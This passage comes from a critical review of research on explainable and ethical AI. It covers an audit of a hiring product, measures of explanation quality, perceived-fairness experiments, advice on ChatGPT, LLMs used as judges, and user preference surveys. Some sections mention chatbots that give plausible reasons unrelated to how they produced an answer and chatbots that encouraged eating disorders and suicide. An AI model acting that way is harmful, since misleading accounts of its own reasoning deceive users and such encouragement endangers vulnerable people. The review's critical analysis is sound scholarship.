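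This doesn't mean the review was dishonest. Researchers inventing a method need a real product to try it on, and they learn more if the developers cooperate. The Reejig authors' affiliations also appear at the top of the survey. The project seems reasonable as a pilot study, but Reejig was soon using it as a selling point. An entry for the HR Tech Awards (2022) describes the product as "powered by the world’s first independently audited ethical AI".

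Savage told UTS that relying on ethical frameworks alone was like "marking your own homework". An outside review is better, but this one had Reejig's chief executive on the research team, and its detailed results were not published. Reejig's customers may have seen them in private, but the people whose careers the software affects have no obvious way to do so.

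## Explanation, fairness and what users want from AI

Zhou and Chen worked with Andreas Holzinger on a survey of ways to judge explanations before they asked what faithfulness score an explanation needs to pass. Holzinger is a computer scientist in Austria who has worked extensively on medical AI. He introduced the idea of "causability", meaning how well an explanation helps a person understand cause and effect, and developed a scale to measure it.

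Holzinger and Zhou seem to have first published together in March 2021, with that survey. Holzinger had already co-edited the 2019 conference volume containing Zhou's experiment with influential water pipes. By 2022, Zhou was listing the Human-Centered AI Lab in Vienna, where Holzinger worked, as a second affiliation.

### What makes an explanation good

In *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations* (2021), Zhou, Gandomi and colleagues divide an explanation's quality into interpretability (how easily people can understand it) and fidelity (how accurately it describes the model). They adapted this scheme from an earlier survey of AI in health care. Each has its own properties, which the table illustrates with the example of a bank whose model has rejected a mortgage application.

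| Property | Part of | How an explanation could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Interpretability | The applicant can read it in two ways |
| Parsimony | Interpretability | It lists 60 factors |
| Broadness | Interpretability | It fits her case and hardly any others |
| Completeness | Fidelity | It covers only part of how the model works |
| Soundness | Fidelity | It blames her income, which the model ignored |

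These properties can conflict. Suppose the bank imitates its complex model with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, and compares the two on 1,000 past applications. A tree with three questions matches the model's answer 880 times, and one with 40 questions matches it 970 times. The small tree is better on size, a measure of parsimony, but the large one is better on agreement with the model, a measure of soundness. Zhou and colleagues argue that the right balance depends on the task and the user. They also conclude that no single set of measures could suit every kind of explanation, which makes a universal pass mark look even less likely.

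Formulas like these are objective and take little effort to use. But nobody knows exactly how a complex model reached its answer, so there is no correct explanation to compare an explanation with. Many formulas get around this by removing pieces of information, as the faithfulness test does. A model trained only on applications that list an income may behave oddly when the income is removed, just because the form is unfamiliar. Researchers can retrain the model without that information, but then they are testing a different model from the one they wanted to explain.

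The alternative is to test explanations on people, either specialists doing real work or members of the public doing a simplified task. Researchers can ask participants how much they trust an explanation, or measure how quickly and accurately participants make decisions and whether they catch errors. Zhou and colleagues suggest using formulas to pick a few promising explanations and then testing those on people. They found no agreement on how many participants such tests need or what tasks participants should do.

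The survey found that tests of explanations with people had come to focus on trust and confidence. This is worrying because a persuasive explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. The survey partly addresses this problem by treating soundness as a separate property and including error detection among its measures. But it also proposes using the skin and pulse signals from Zhou's research to assess explanations, and those could at best show that people were convinced.

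### Perceived fairness

The survey left out explanations of fairness, which it treated as a separate ethical principle. *Towards Explainability for AI Fairness*, by Zhou, Chen and Holzinger, then reviewed research on how explanation and fairness are related. The three also worked on an experiment that varied both.

In *Fairness and Explanation in AI-Informed Decision Making* (2022), Angerschmid, Zhou and colleagues tested 25 university students online because of the pandemic. In half the tasks, a simulated AI set a fictional customer's monthly health insurance rate from details such as age, gender and smoking. In the other half, it decided whether a fictional patient needed treatment immediately or could wait for the next free appointment. The students accepted or rejected each decision. They then rated six statements about their trust in the system and one about how fairly it treated women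 and men.

In some tasks, the researchers told the students that the system was biased, for example that men paid 30 euros more than women with similar profiles. In others, they said that it treated men and women alike, or they said nothing about its fairness. They combined each of these conditions with one of two explanations or with none. One explanation showed how much each factor had counted ("feature importance"), and the other showed similar and contrasting cases. Each student did 18 tasks, covering every combination in both scenarios.

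| Comparison | Trust | Perceived fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Description as biased, against no information | Lower (p < .001) | Lower (p < .001) |
| Description as fair, against no information | No significant difference (p = .052) | Higher (p = .023) |
| Feature importance, against no explanation | Higher (p < .001) | Higher (p < .001) |
| Example cases, against no explanation | Higher (p < .001) | Higher (p < .001) |
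| Biased system only: feature importance, against no explanation | Higher (p = .006) | Higher (p = .015) |
| Biased system only: example cases, against no explanation | No significant difference (p = .185) | No significant difference (p = .175) |

Students who had just read that the system discriminated by gender still trusted it more, and thought it fairer, if they could see how much each factor counted. Some of the extra trust may be reasonable, because the trust statements are partly about competence and consistency, and a biased system can be consistent. The rise in perceived fairness is harder to defend, because the explanation did not change how the system treated anyone.

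The evidence is fairly weak. The analysis treats 450 ratings from 25 students as if they were independent, so the p-values are less reliable than they look. The researchers also loosened their significance threshold from .017 to .025, which let them count the result with p = .023 as significant. In the abstract, they report that the scenario influenced trust and perceived fairness, but their overall comparison found no significant difference between insurance and medicine on either.

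Angerschmid and colleagues suggest that designers adjust the type of explanation and the fairness statement to "maximise user trust and perception of fairness". Taken literally, this advice would help an insurer make a discriminatory system more acceptable without fixing it. They presumably didn't intend that, and they mention that it is hard to know whether a plausible explanation is accurate. They cite *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) as finding that a model's accuracy matters more to trust than explanations do, and that nonsensical explanations can reduce trust. But that loss of trust protects people only from explanations they can recognise as nonsense.

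In the published reviews of Angerschmid and colleagues' paper, one reviewer pointed out that it studies how fair people think a system is, not how fair its output is. Other researchers have since studied the decisions themselves. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports this benefit for parole decisions.

### Advice about ChatGPT

Chatbots made persuasive wrong answers much more common because they can write a fluent justification for almost anything. Zhou, Müller, Holzinger and Chen (2023) responded with a set of "commandments" in *Ethical ChatGPT*, about six months after ChatGPT came out. The paper contains no experiment, and the May 2023 preprint seems hurried because its acknowledgements still thank "A, B, and C", which is template text.

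The paper's advice to users is mostly to check everything they intend to use as fact, avoid using answers they don't understand and ignore emotional language. It advises developers to protect children and other vulnerable people, connect the model to expert knowledge and make it give reasons for its answers. It also advises regulators not to over-regulate or let one organisation control too much information, and ethicists to work with experts in other fields.

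Some of this still holds, especially the warning about "blind trust" and the call to protect vulnerable people, but other parts now look dated. The paper describes a program that writes text for a person to read and check. Chatbots can now search the web and link to sources, which partly meets the request for expert knowledge. They can also carry out tasks such as sending emails, and checking their work afterwards is little help once an email has been sent.

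The advice to ignore emotional language also looks too simple. In a 2025 paper that Zhou co-wrote, Carroll and colleagues cite reports of chatbots encouraging eating disorders and suicide. A person in that much distress probably can't ignore what the chatbot writes.

Zhou and colleagues wrote that users can presume scientific statements to be accurate, unlike statements in fiction. This advice was poor even in 2023, because it contradicts their own rule about checking and because people are likely to believe false claims written in scientific language.

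Zhou and colleagues argue that a chatbot's reasons for its answers build trust and help users follow its "thought process". But a chatbot can write a clear, sensible reason that has little to do with how it produced the answer. By the standards of the 2021 survey, such an explanation would be interpretable but not sound. Zhou and colleagues respond that users should verify what they read, which works for a date or a reference but not for a claim about what happened inside the model.

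### Who can judge an explanation?

A persuasive explanation would be less dangerous if people trusted faithful ones more. *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, by Wang, Zhou, Yiqiao Li and Chen (2024), examined whether they do, using a simulated task about predicting students' performance. An explanation is robust if it stays much the same when the input changes slightly. For example, if a student misses one more class, the main reason given for her predicted grade should not switch from attendance to homework.

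The researchers found that different levels of fidelity and robustness significantly affected trust. This finding is relevant to the objection but can't resolve it, because an explanation can describe a model perfectly when the model is wrong. A person who trusts the explanation for its fidelity may still accept the wrong answer.

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so the same four researchers next studied whether large language models could judge explanations instead. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 people, mostly researchers and students, with two models, GPT-4o and a small model from Mistral. Each judge classified six flowers as one of two iris species from their measurements, with one of two explanations or none. The judges then rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for understandability,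 satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trustworthiness.

One explanation came from LIME, a method that makes small changes to the input and fits a simple model to the results to estimate how much each feature affected the prediction. For one flower, LIME gave petal length a weight of 0.19 towards the species virginica and gave each of the other three measurements a weight between −0.01 and 0.03. The other explanation showed similar flowers from the training data.

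The language models and the people both gave significantly different ratings when there was an explanation and when there was none. The language models also rated the two explanations differently on most questions, while the people did not. People's accuracy at naming the species changed significantly with the explanation, but GPT-4o's did not. Wang and colleagues concluded that language models could help with evaluation but were not ready to replace people.

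The researchers ran each language model 38 times to match the number of people, which makes the comparison look more balanced than it is. Repeated runs of one model are not like 38 different people, and GPT-4o gave almost the same scores every time. Its F values, which compare the differences between conditions with the variation within them, were all above 5,000, while the people's were between 21 and 30 on the same ratings.

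The flowers were also an easy test. The dataset is a standard teaching example, so it was very probably in GPT-4o's training data. The judges were supposed to rely only on the explanation, but they also had the average measurements of each species. The flower in the LIME example has petals 5.6 cm long, which matches the virginica average.

More importantly, every explanation in the study pointed to the right species, so the researchers could not test whether a person or a language model would notice a misleading one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing less accurate explanations in future. Both language models are now well out of date, so the finding that they were not ready is weak evidence about current ones. Wang and colleagues also argue that people need to be part of the test because explanations are meant for them, and this argument holds up better.

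### What users choose

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked what people would want designers to build into AI systems, whereas trust ratings show how people react to existing systems. Paul Burke of UTS and Sabine Ammon of the Technical University of Berlin co-wrote the paper, *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*. The team recruited 829 people: 246 in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia.

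Each participant imagined getting medical treatment, applying for a loan or taking a course. They made 11 choices between two AI systems, each described by four ethical principles out of a possible 11. The researchers then estimated a weight for each principle from the choices. In their basic model, a system's value V is roughly the sum of the weights of its principles, and:

chance of choosing system A = e^V(A) ÷ (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

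Privacy had the highest weight, at 0.226, followed by justice and fairness at 0.176 and transparency at 0.155. Solidarity was the baseline, at zero, and sustainability was not significantly higher. The formula implies that 56 per cent of people would choose a system that offers privacy over an otherwise identical one that offers solidarity. Carroll and colleagues describe the top principles in their health example as "overwhelmingly preferred", which greatly exaggerates an average result this close to an even split.

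The average hides some strong preferences. The researchers found four groups of people, with similar choices within each. The last column is calculated with the same formula, using each group's weights.

| Group | Share of participants | Favourite principle | Chance of choosing it over solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-centric | 13% | Privacy | 83% |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | Justice and fairness | 64% |
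| Ethically disengaged | 47% | Responsibility | 52% |
| Safety conscious | 8% | Avoiding harm | 89% |

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the largest group trusts institutions to oversee AI and so sees no need to think about the details. That is possible, but paid participants who clicked without reading would produce nearly the same result.

Avoiding harm counted for more in medicine and fairness came first for loans, which makes sense. The differences between countries are harder to interpret. Privacy had a weight of 0.372 in Australia but only 0.076 in China, where most of the other weights were low too. Chinese participants may care less about these principles, or they may have chosen less consistently, which would push all the weights towards zero. They were also recruited through a different website and read a translation. The researchers' test showed that the countries differed, but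 it could not establish which of these factors explained the difference.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that survey choices may not match behaviour, since people who say they value privacy still use services that put it at risk. They also warn that companies could market their ethics without improving their systems.

More fundamentally, users' preferences do not settle what is ethical. Carroll and colleagues write that developers of a health system can "appropriately" give sustainability and solidarity less priority because users care less about them. The study described solidarity to participants in three phrases, one of which was "Rights of workers are respected". A patient's lack of interest in workers' rights does not justify a developer treating workers worse. Human-centred AI is meant to serve workers too, but this study asked only about users.

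Carroll and colleagues argue that moral arguments have not worked because companies answer to shareholders and treat ethics as an optional extra. They suggest that evidence that customers want privacy or fairness may achieve more than another list of principles. This is a good argument for using preferences to persuade companies, but not for letting preferences decide which principles matter. Zhou and Chen had earlier wanted ethical requirements to be compulsory, and Carroll and colleagues also support regulation and legal liability. Their results strengthen the case for compulsion, because a company would have little commercial reason to behave ethically if nearly half its customers hardly considered ethics when choosing a product.
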